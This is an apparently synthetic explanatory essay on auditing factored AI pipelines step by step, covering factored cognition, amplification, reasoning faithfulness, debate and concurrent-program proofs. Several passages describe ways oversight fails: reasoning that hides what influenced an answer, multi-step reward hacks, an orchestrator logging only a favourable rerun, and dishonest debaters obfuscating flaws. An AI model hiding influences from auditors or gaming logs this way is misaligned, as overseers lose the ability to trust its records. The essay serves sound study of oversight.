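# Can factored AI pipelines be audited step by step when their components share information?

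## What a factored pipeline is and what it means to audit one

A factored pipeline is an AI system that splits a task into subtasks, handles each one in a separate model call or agent, and combines the results. Each model call, agent or ordinary program in the pipeline is a component. Splitting the task lets the system do work too long for a single call. It also lets an inspector read each component's input and output. A step-by-step audit judges the pipeline by checking these recorded inputs and outputs one component at a time.

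Whether we can conclude anything about a whole pipeline from good results on each component depends heavily on what the components share, and in current practice they share a lot. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes multi-agent systems as ones whose agents have authority over tools, share a persistent memory and coordinate through messages.

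### Factored cognition

The idea is older than language-model agents, and its first components were people. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, worked on it under the name factored cognition. Its project statement, *Factored Cognition*, defines the term as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", done by contributors who don't know the big picture. The statement includes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. Every copy then gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. The question is how much this tree of workers could do that the person alone could not.

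In a talk from May 2018, Ought described how to run this with real people. Each question gets a workspace, where one person can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in other workspaces. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and nobody spends more than a short time, say 15 minutes, in any of them. According to the talk, this arrangement guarantees that "there is no unobserved latent state that is accumulated over time". This means that everything a worker learns about the problem is in the text of their workspace, which is saved. The guarantee doesn't cover what they already knew. By December, Ought (2018) had built software that gave each workspace a time budget and capped the number of characters going in and out.

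The talk also gives a more exact version. A context is a frozen copy of a workspace, and the human policy is a stateless map from contexts to actions. Stateless means that the action depends only on the context. If that holds, an auditor who has the context has everything relevant. A question about a whole book can't contain the book, so Ought let messages include pointers, which are references that a worker may open or leave closed. The auditor then also needs to know which pointers the worker opened. In one version of the system, opening a pointer was a typed command, so it left a trace.

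Ought pursued this approach for safety, since a system built this way could reach a bad outcome only through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. The talk called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point than training a system on results alone.

Two years later Ought (2020) applied the same division to judging arguments. An expert made a claim about a film review and backed it with a tree of subclaims and quotations. Each judge saw only one step of the tree. A judge looking at the top claim had to assume that the subclaims were true and say how likely the claim then was. The tree counted as valid only if every step did, a rule that Ought called "weakest-link" semantics. This is almost a pure step-by-step audit. However, Ought stipulated the rule for combining the verdicts, and somebody still has to show that the combined verdicts are accurate.

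### Amplification and the supervision of process

Ought wanted recorded reasoning steps as training data for a method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human expert H receives a question Q, puts subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ to copies of a model X, and composes an answer A from the subanswers. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). A second model learns from these transcripts to stand in for H, and X learns to give directly the answer that the whole team would have produced. The cycle then repeats with the improved X as the assistant. Each round leaves readable steps, but the finished X does not work through them. According to the paper, X's actual procedure will generally not mirror the decomposition, which is discarded after training. An audit of the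 steps therefore checks the team's work but not how the trained X reaches its answers.

The preference for visible steps also appears in the choice of how to train a model. Outcome-based supervision scores a model's final result, while process-based supervision scores each step of its reasoning, including the last. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes final-answer errors, which are wrong results, from trace errors, which are wrong steps in a solution whose result is right. In a 2022 post, Ought argued for supervising process because many long tasks offer no outcome to score in time, and because a capable system may learn to game whatever outcome measure it is given. However, the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step scores as harder to collect than outcome scores, and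 easier to exploit if they are badly specified.

That survey writes the process reward as a sum over steps, Σₜ rₜ(x, z₁:ₜ), where x is the problem and z₁:ₜ is all the reasoning up to step t. The scorer of step t may therefore read everything before it. A step-by-step audit of a factored pipeline is stricter because it judges each component only on its own input and output.

### A loan pipeline and its log

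A bank might handle personal loans with four components. A reader summarises the application. A checker verifies the figures against the applicant's documents. A decider approves or refuses. An orchestrator starts each of the other three and passes it the texts it needs.

Researchers have built systems much like these. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training study from Google DeepMind, used a two-step version in which a model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates underwriting with a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, followed by a review stage. The checker resembles a prototype described in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), which extracts rules from a lender's policy documents and tests applications against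 them to help human reviewers.

One of the sample applications in *MONA* is from a 38-year-old teacher who has a yearly income of $61,468 and yearly expenses of $61,113, and asks for $5,000. Suppose she wants to repay it over five years, and the bank forbids yearly repayments larger than the applicant's yearly surplus. The auditor's log of the run might look like this.

| Component | Recorded input | Recorded output | What the auditor checks |
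|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The application; an instruction to summarise it | Teacher, 38; income $61,468; expenses $61,113; wants $5,000 over five years | The summary agrees with the application |
| Checker | The summary; payslips and bank statements | Figures confirmed; surplus $355 a year | The figures agree with the documents, and the subtraction is right |
| Decider | The summary; the checker's note; the lending rule | Refuse: repayments of at least $1,000 a year exceed the surplus | The decision follows from the rule and the two notes |
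| Orchestrator | The outputs of the other three | Each text passed on unaltered | Every input matches the output it came from |

The law is starting to require logs of roughly this kind. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) notes that, from 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act obliges systems that assess people's creditworthiness to allow automatic recording of events.

Real logs often record less than the table does. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the step. It adds that retries, approvals and handoffs rarely appear as identifiable phases. At the bank, if the decider refused a borderline applicant and the orchestrator ran it again, got an approval and logged only the second run, all four rows would pass with no record of the refusal.

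### Three premises

From a clean log the auditor would like to conclude that the pipeline handled the application properly. The inference needs three premises:

1. Each step passes its check.
2. The log is complete: it records everything that influenced the step.
3. The steps compose: if they all pass, they combine into a sound whole.

Let xᵢ be the recorded input of component i and yᵢ its output. The checks pass if Cᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) holds for every i. The log is complete if, apart from randomness, each output depends only on the recorded input, so that yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ). With a hidden influence s, yᵢ would instead be fᵢ(xᵢ, s). The steps compose if C₁, …, Cₙ together imply S, the property the auditor wants the whole pipeline to have.

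A complete log adds little when a step has only one correct output. If the checker's subtraction is right, it is right whatever else the model read. Completeness matters when a check accepts more than one output. Suppose the bank's rule lets the decider either approve or refuse borderline applicants, and the decider has picked up each applicant's nationality from somewhere outside its recorded input. It can then approve borderline applicants of one nationality and refuse those of another, and each decision will pass the check. Completeness also matters when the auditor reads a sample of runs and extrapolates to the rest, because a hidden influence may take values in the unread runs that it never took in the sample.

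Sharing information mostly doesn't affect whether checks pass, since a check concerns two texts already on file. It mainly harms completeness and composition. A memory store that every component can read is enough to break completeness. The decider's output may depend on a note that the reader left there last week about another applicant, while the decider's row in the log still lists only a summary, a checker's note and a rule.

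Even with a perfect log, components that each obey their own rules can together break a rule of the system. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a simple example. Two agents share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 or nothing, the other may spend $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own local state. If both spend, they exceed the budget by $5,000 even though each has obeyed its rules. The bank could overspend in the same way if two deciders lent from one fund.

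Arslan reports a less obvious case from Janus itself, a system that holds back an agent's action until a signed log contains the decision permitting it. The software had tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step instead of to the particular proposal, so an approval of 100 could count as an approval of 1,000,000. Re-deriving each verdict in isolation could not reveal the fault, because it lay in the link between the approval and what was approved. Farquhar and colleagues describe a related problem in training, the multi-step reward hack, which is an undesired strategy that earns a high return through steps "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for it.

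### What the auditor wants to know

Different auditors want to draw different conclusions from a log. Some want to know whether a decision was correct, such as whether refusing the teacher was right under the bank's rule. A full record of one run can settle that.

Secrecy is a different kind of aim because checking it requires comparing two runs. If the bank must not use nationality in its decisions, the auditor needs to know whether an otherwise identical applicant from another country would have got the same decision, which the record of a single run can't show. Farquhar and colleagues therefore test for secrecy by changing only the nationality on an application.

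When a bank's pipeline has refused a sound applicant, the bank wants to know which component to repair. *AgentForesight* (2026) calls this search for the cause post-hoc failure attribution, and contrasts it with auditing a run as it unfolds, when the auditor can't yet see the later steps. Nian and colleagues point out that responsibility often runs along a chain of delegation, so a log that records only the last component to act is not enough to trace it. When several components jointly caused the failure, the auditor has to reconstruct a whole section of the network of interactions. According to *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, 2026), current practice requires the evaluator to master the domain and hold the entire history of the interaction in one context, which factoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

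A given kind of sharing may hurt one aim without affecting another. For example, if the reader and the checker both fail on the same badly scanned payslips, the pipeline's results are less likely to be correct, but this shared weakness doesn't reveal confidential information.

### How components come to share information

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) argues that auditors should follow the full run of an agent system instead of its final response, and that the channels between components have so far gone largely unaudited. Explicit channels are only part of the problem. Components can come to depend on one another by at least five routes:

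- Messages: one component's output enters another's input, and its wording may carry more than its plain content.
- Shared stores: several components read and write the same file, database or memory.
- Activations: one model hands another its internal numerical state in place of text.
- Common weights: several components run on the same underlying model, and tend to make the same mistakes.
- Joint training: components trained together towards one final score adapt to each other.

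Ought warned in its 2022 post that joint training, which optimises a whole system for one metric, "messes with the meaning of the components", until nobody can interpret them in isolation. Besides its messages, iterated amplification already involved two of the other routes. All of its helpers were copies of one model, and they all worked from a single set of activations, because Christiano and colleagues saved computation by having the model encode a long context once and reusing that encoding for every subquestion.

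## What separate contexts gain and what they cost

The simplest way to make sure that a log records everything a component read is to let the component read only what is logged. A model's context is everything it can read when it produces an output. A component is isolated when its context holds only its own subtask and the inputs openly passed to it. Developers already isolate subagents, which handle subtasks for another agent, though mainly to keep side tasks from cluttering the main conversation. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes Claude Code, a coding agent, as doing this by giving each subagent its own context window.

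Isolation can also deprive a component of information it needs. In 2023, researchers measured both the benefit and the drawback of isolation on the same questions, and their study is still the closest thing to a direct test.

### Splitting a question across contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Models usually write their reasoning as a chain of thought, a series of steps followed by an answer, all in one context. Earlier studies had found that these steps may omit what influenced the answer, and that the answer may not depend on the steps.

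The alternative they tested, factored decomposition, works like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions. Some of them may refer to the answers of others.
2. Each subquestion that doesn't depend on another goes to the model in a new context, without the original question or the other subquestions.
3. The answers go back to the context that holds the list. There the model copies, deletes or edits the remaining subquestions, and fills in the answers they referred to.
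4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes a marker meaning that it has enough information.
5. A final prompt shows the model the original question together with all the subquestions and answers, and the model chooses an answer.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model generated questions about when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and answered yes.

Only step 2 is isolated. The model sees the whole question when it writes the subquestions and again when it gives the final answer.

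The researchers compared this with a variant in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context, with the original question visible throughout. The formats are nearly the same, so any difference between the two methods' results is mostly due to isolation. However, the one-context variant puts the subquestions and answers in the model's own turn in the dialogue, while the final prompt of factored decomposition puts them in the user's turn.

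### What isolation changed

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. They reported accuracy and three measures of faithfulness.

To measure truncation sensitivity, they cut the reasoning off after each step, starting with no reasoning, and checked whether the model still gave its original answer. They plotted the percentage of unchanged answers against the percentage of reasoning shown, and the score is the area between that curve and the 100% line. A small area means the answer was settled early and the later steps hardly mattered.

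Corruption sensitivity is the percentage of final answers that changed after the model inserted a mistake into one step, in a separate context, and continued the reasoning from there.

The third measure, biased-context accuracy change, is how many percentage points accuracy changes when the prompt contains a misleading cue. It averages the results of two tests. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, all the worked examples in the prompt have the answer "A", and the researchers count only questions whose correct answer is something else.

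| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Biased-context accuracy change (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| – user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| – all worked examples have answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

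The model was more suggestible when it asked subquestions within one context than when it used an ordinary chain of thought. A wrong suggestion lowered its score by 29.1 points, compared with 9.2 points when the subquestions went to separate contexts. The "always A" cue had little effect on any of the three methods, and the researchers attributed the small gain under factored decomposition to noise. The averages therefore almost entirely reflect the suggestion test.

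Isolation also accounts for most of the rise in truncation sensitivity. Corruption sensitivity, however, tripled as soon as the model wrote its reasoning as questions and answers, and separate contexts added only another five points. At least by this measure, someone who only wants the final answer to depend on the written steps could get most of the benefit without separate contexts.

The suggestion test matters most for auditing. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so an auditor checking a subquestion against its answer would have had no sign that something else in the context had influenced the answer. When each subquestion is answered in its own context, the suggestion can reach the answer only through the subquestion, which is in the log.

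However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected isolation to help only as long as the subquestions don't contain the biasing feature. A model that has read a user's suggestion that The Shins are the younger band might ask "Why did The Shins form so late?", and the isolated context would then start from a false premise. The suggestion can also affect the final answer directly, because the model reads it again when choosing an answer and can disregard subanswers that conflict with it. The averages don't show how much of the remaining 9.2-point loss came from each effect. At the bank, an isolated decider would likewise learn an applicant's nationality if the reader's summary mentioned it, although the auditor could at least find it there.

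### What isolation cost

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with decomposition in one context, which was most of the gain from reasoning. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. Reasoning in one context added about six points to that, and factored decomposition added about two. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the model scored 85.7% with factored decomposition, less than the 88.0% it scored without reasoning.

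Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then asked it again. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one of the options. Splitting a question also can't supply missing facts. According to *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), it helps in such cases by making models more likely to say "I don't know".

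Isolation doesn't always lower accuracy. *MoE-Context* (Navale, 2026) tested a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on questions that each asked for a value from one of sixteen files and logs. The model answered 93 of 120 questions correctly when it saw all sixteen and 119 when it saw only the relevant one. Most of the material was a distraction, and the model didn't have to pick out the right file itself. Factored decomposition is harder because the model has to work out what each context will need.

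### Evidence from newer models

The 2023 results come from one model that is now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published the same three-way comparison on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Later studies are relevant to parts of the comparison.

Models' written reasoning still often omits influences on their answers, which is the problem isolation was meant to address. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. An earlier study found a rate of only 39% for the same model, probably in part because it used less explicit hints and a narrower definition of acknowledgement. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a figure below 20% for reasoning models. These rates depend too much on the test to be good estimates for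 an auditor's own pipeline, but in every case a large share of influences went unrecorded.

More training in reasoning may not make a model's reasoning more faithful. In the two model families that *RFEval* (2026) compared, adding reinforcement learning on checkable answers to supervised fine-tuning consistently made the reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of recent models and found that some of them, including Grok-4, hardly ever changed their answer. A model might also keep its answer because it has several independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient alone, so the result doesn't prove that the steps played no part in producing the answer.

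Newer evidence also suggests that removing text from a context works better than asking a model to disregard it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman tested whether seven small open-weight models would go back to answering as if the conversation had never happened, using two sets of questions, for fourteen combinations of model and question set. Telling the model to ignore the conversation, or retracting the claim, restored its original behaviour in only two or three combinations, while deleting the conversation restored it in all fourteen.

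Shnaidman also raised average accuracy from 37% to 93% without deleting the conversation, by adding trusted evidence about the question. That evidence came from the benchmark itself, and most pipelines couldn't count on having a source that reliable.

A similar effect appears when models review finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, judge an output more leniently in the context that produced it than in a new one, and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. Part of the apparent benefit of isolation in the 2023 comparison may therefore have come from moving the subanswers out of the model's own turn.

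Other tests of fresh-context review have found less benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and review in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Song had to discard one run because its records looked unreliable, and could not verify the other runs from the same model. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison did not test isolation alone.

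The argument that separate contexts keep out unwanted influences has held up since 2023, but the size of the benefit on a current reasoning model is unknown.

Navale also gives a small example of how influence gets past isolation. With an earlier failed attempt at a question in its context, the model copied the attempt's wrong value in 26 of 30 cases. Hiding the attempt but leaving a one-line note about it reduced this to 5 cases, and in all 5 the note repeated the wrong value. Hiding the notes as well reduced it to zero. A summary passed between isolated components can spread an error in the same way.

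### When every step passes and the claim is false

Isolation can also mislead the people who check the steps, as Ought found in its 2020 experiment. Each judge saw a single step of an argument about a film review. One expert built the argument tree, and a second could add quotations as rebuttals. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the top claim did no better than chance, so any success with the trees had to come from the arguments.

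Several judges rated each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their ratings and called the step valid if that rating exceeded a threshold. A claim passed only if every step was valid. On trees with two levels, the best setting passed 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision was therefore 0.91 (the share of passed claims that were true), and its recall was 0.42 (the share of true claims that passed).

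Ought picked this unusual setting after seeing the results. It took almost the lowest rating that any judge gave a step and required only that this rating exceed 23%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which someone might well have chosen in advance, precision fell to 0.60. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the verdict depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings. The experiment therefore shows that separate checks can provide some information about the whole claim, but not that they do so reliably.

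Some false claims passed because the judges saw only short quotations from a review, not the whole text. The quotation alone made the claim more than 60% likely, but anyone who had read the whole review would have put it below 10%. One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer was mocking immature people in their twenties, one of whom was a college graduate. A rebuttal would have needed a short quotation that made this clear, and the evidence was scattered across the review.

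The judges in such a case do nothing wrong. The quotation supports the claim, so the step passes its check, and the log records exactly what each judge read. The failure is in how the steps combine, because nobody checked the quotation against the rest of the review. The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose the teacher also states in her application that her contract ends in June. If the summary includes her income but omits the end date, everything in it still matches the application, and the decider can calculate from it without error.

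Nine false claims passed at the 50% threshold, most of them for more than one reason. In eight, the judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence behind it, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated. Lost context was a less common problem, with ambiguous or figurative quotations contributing to three. Short quotations also caused problems for true claims, because a reviewer may convey that a film is good through a long description of its scenes without ever saying so. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve failures among true claims.

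Automated fact-checkers have the same weakness. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events so that the story became false, even though each event, taken alone, was still true. For example, if a man's violence led a woman to leave him, the new version might put her leaving first, so that it seems to have caused the violence.

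FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and checks each one, scored 50.5 at telling the false stories from the accurate ones, where 50 is chance. The same language model scored 64.2 when it read the whole text at once, which is better but still far from solving the problem. Two checkers that worked sentence by sentence scored about 56. Zheng and colleagues improved on the piecewise checkers by adding a check of the order of events. Somebody may likewise have to check the relations between steps in a factored pipeline, as well as the steps themselves.

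### Finding and repairing weak steps

If a component fails because it lacks context, its developer can give it more. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine for doing this, developed at Ought. A developer starts with a simple pipeline and runs it on questions with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer goes through a recorded trace of every call to find the step that failed. The developer may then split the step further, let the model reason before answering, or show it more of the source, before repeating the cycle.

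One task was to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version of the pipeline looked for the most relevant section of the paper and then answered from it. If the answer was wrong, the trace showed whether the pipeline had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on this task, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had stuck to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers in language processing.

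These gains are over baselines that split the task less, so here splitting raised accuracy, whereas isolation lowered it in the study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The results differ partly because the papers here were long and the models of the time used long contexts poorly. A person also had to redesign the steps by hand, with the right answers available.

The result is encouraging for auditors who want to find the component to repair. It is less useful for judging whether a pipeline's answer is right when nobody knows the correct one. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and others that when a model could answer all of a question's subquestions, it still got the question wrong about 40% of the time. The models are from 2022, and writing out the reasoning lowered this rate, but answering the subquestions correctly didn't guarantee a correct final answer.

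### Very small messages

Giving a component more context adds risk if some inputs are dangerous. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, worried about this when many copies of a human overseer answer a question together. If one copy goes wrong by chance, the others can outvote it, but an argument clever enough to turn one copy against the group would turn every copy that read it. Such an input, which Christiano calls an attack, could arrive with the original question, and a corrupted copy could pass it on in its answers.

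Christiano's remedy was to let each overseer see only inputs too simple to contain an attack. He measured the complexity of a query Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process generates Q. A query with a probability of 1 in 10⁸ has a complexity of about 27 bits. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and he didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

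The lower number is small enough to test. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and Christiano guessed that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find ten to a thousand times as many as by random sampling.

For this to work, each subquestion has to be simpler than the question it came from. Christiano argued that a subquestion will be simpler if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent. This design therefore requires the loss of context that misled Ought's judges.

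Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls this low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer might spend anything from 15 minutes to a day on an input and read as much of it as time allows. Saunders treats Christiano's numbers as the number of different inputs an overseer may ever see, and calculates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ allows about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. The limit applies both to the question and to answers from other copies. An overseer can pass on longer material, but only without looking at it.

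Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer has so few possible inputs that one could record the human's response to each and replace the human with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a team of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

Such a team would lose whatever people know but can't put into words. A translator relies on a feel for the language that works only on whole sentences, and no overseer would see one. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped the group could learn to make safe use of outside help, such as human translators. Saunders concludes that the system would no longer be learning from humans how to reason. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the system would learn that method.

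They would also have to make sure that harmless steps don't add up to a harmful result. In Saunders's example, an overseer might split the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" Each step looks harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for a rough model of the user's values, which may be far from what the user wanted. Small messages limit how much can pass between components, but they don't ensure that harmless steps combine into a harmless result.

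Saunders ended up more nervous about amplification than before. The high-bandwidth version is easier to build and to believe in, but the more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that one is corrupted and spreads the damage. The low-bandwidth version is meant to prevent this, but it loses abilities that nobody has yet shown how to recover.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

An argument can defeat step-by-step checking even if its components share nothing. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports debates between people about physics questions, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a very large number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no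 prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The debater can then split each range into smaller ones, almost all of which contain no factor, so an auditor who samples a few steps will nearly always find them correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust such an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay right despite a few flaws. They saw this as a limit on amplification as well as on debate.

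In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into q subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and is rewarded in proportion to the error. If one subclaim is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, and so gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can match any dishonest prover this way with comparable computing effort, as long as q is small. The result is theoretical, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.

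The protocol guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of its q steps to hold, as under Ought's weakest-link rule, then ρ = q, the highest value possible. For an argument like that, the protocol saves no work compared with checking every step.

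## Why proofs about program parts fail when the parts share state

The same question arises for ordinary programs, where it has exact answers. Computer scientists have proved facts about programs one part at a time since the 1960s. In the 1970s they worked out why such proofs can fail when several parts run at once and share state, meaning anything that one part can change and another can read. They also found repairs, but each requires knowing something about the parts that a pipeline's auditor may not know.

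### Hoare triples

Most of these proofs use a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before a piece of program S runs, then the postcondition Q is true when S finishes. P and Q are statements about the program's variables. The triple does not guarantee that S finishes.

For example, the triple {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is true, where the assignment x := x + 1 increases x by 1. With Hoare's rule for assignments, we find what must be true beforehand by substituting x + 1 for x in the postcondition. This gives x + 1 = 1, or x = 0.

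Another rule joins programs that run one after the other. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} are true, so is {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}. For example, adding 1 takes x from 0 to 1, and adding 2 takes it from 1 to 3, so doing both takes it from 0 to 3. The separate proofs combine because R is still true when S₂ starts. Proofs about the components of the bank's loan pipeline can combine in the same way if the components take turns and each receives exactly what the previous one wrote.

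A proved triple covers more than an auditor's check of one logged step because it applies to every run that starts with P true, including unrecorded runs.

### Two programs and one variable

Suppose x is 0, program A adds 1 to it, and program B adds 2. Each program has a simple proof:

- A: {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}
- B: {x = 0} x := x + 2 {x = 2}

If both programs run at the same time on the same x, x ends up as 3 whichever goes first, so both conclusions are false even though both proofs are sound. This assumes that each addition is atomic, meaning that neither program can act in the middle of the other's addition.

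A's conclusion can fail in two ways. If B runs first, x is already 2 when A starts, so A's precondition is false and its triple doesn't apply. If B runs second, A sets x to 1, but B then changes it. Either way, B has interfered with A, meaning it made a change that falsifies A's proved result.

If the additions aren't atomic, even the total can be wrong. Each program might read x, compute the sum, then write it back. If both read 0 before either writes, the second write replaces the first, and x ends up as 1 or 2.

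### Checking each proof against the other program

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, showed how to repair such proofs. Their method has two stages. First, prove each program correct as if nothing else were running, and write down an assertion before each statement and at the end. Then take every assignment T in one program and every assertion R in the other program's proof, and check that T can't make R false:

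{R ∧ pre(T)} T {R}

Here pre(T) is the precondition of T, and ∧ means "and". If every check succeeds, the proofs are interference-free. Then, if all the programs' preconditions are true at the start, running the programs in parallel makes all their postconditions true.

The original proofs about A and B fail at once. A's precondition is x = 0, and B's addition makes it false. However, the programs also satisfy triples with weaker assertions:

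- A: {x = 0 or x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}
- B: {x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

These pass all four checks. In each, only one value of x satisfies both the assertion at risk and the precondition of the other program's step.

| Assertion at risk | Other program's step | x before | x after | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's precondition: x = 0 or 2 | B adds 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
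| A's postcondition: x = 1 or 3 | B adds 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| B's precondition: x = 0 or 1 | A adds 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B's postcondition: x = 2 or 3 | A adds 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

At the end, x is 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it must be 3. Each program's conclusion is weaker than before, but together they give the exact result.

The same kind of check exposes a fault at a bank where two deciders lend from one fund. Suppose each decider confirms that the fund holds at least $5,000 and then pays out $5,000. The proof that the fund never goes below zero requires "the fund holds at least $5,000" to stay true between the confirmation and the payment. The other decider's payment can make it false, and a fund with exactly $5,000 can end up $5,000 below zero. Owicki and Gries's language has a statement for such cases, "await B then S", which waits until B is true and then runs S without interruption.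 If confirming and paying form a single await statement, the other decider can't pay out between them.

### What inputs and outputs leave out

*Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) says the central idea of Owicki and Gries is to compose the proofs of the components instead of their correctness statements. This matters for audits because two components can produce the same outputs from the same inputs when each runs alone, but behave differently when they run alongside others.

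Suppose one program adds 2 to i in a single step, and another adds 1 twice. Starting from 0, both produce 2. If each runs in parallel with a program that sets i to 0, the single-step program can leave i at 0 or 2. The two-step program can also leave it at 1, because the reset can fall between its two additions. To predict this difference, an auditor needs to know what happens to the shared variable while the programs run, as well as what each program does to its input.

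Sometimes a proof needs more than the intermediate values. If x starts at 0 and two programs each add 1 to it, the result is always 2, but assertions about x alone can't prove this. Each program's precondition must allow x = 0, because x starts there, so each postcondition must allow x = 1. Even together, the postconditions can't rule out a final value of 1.

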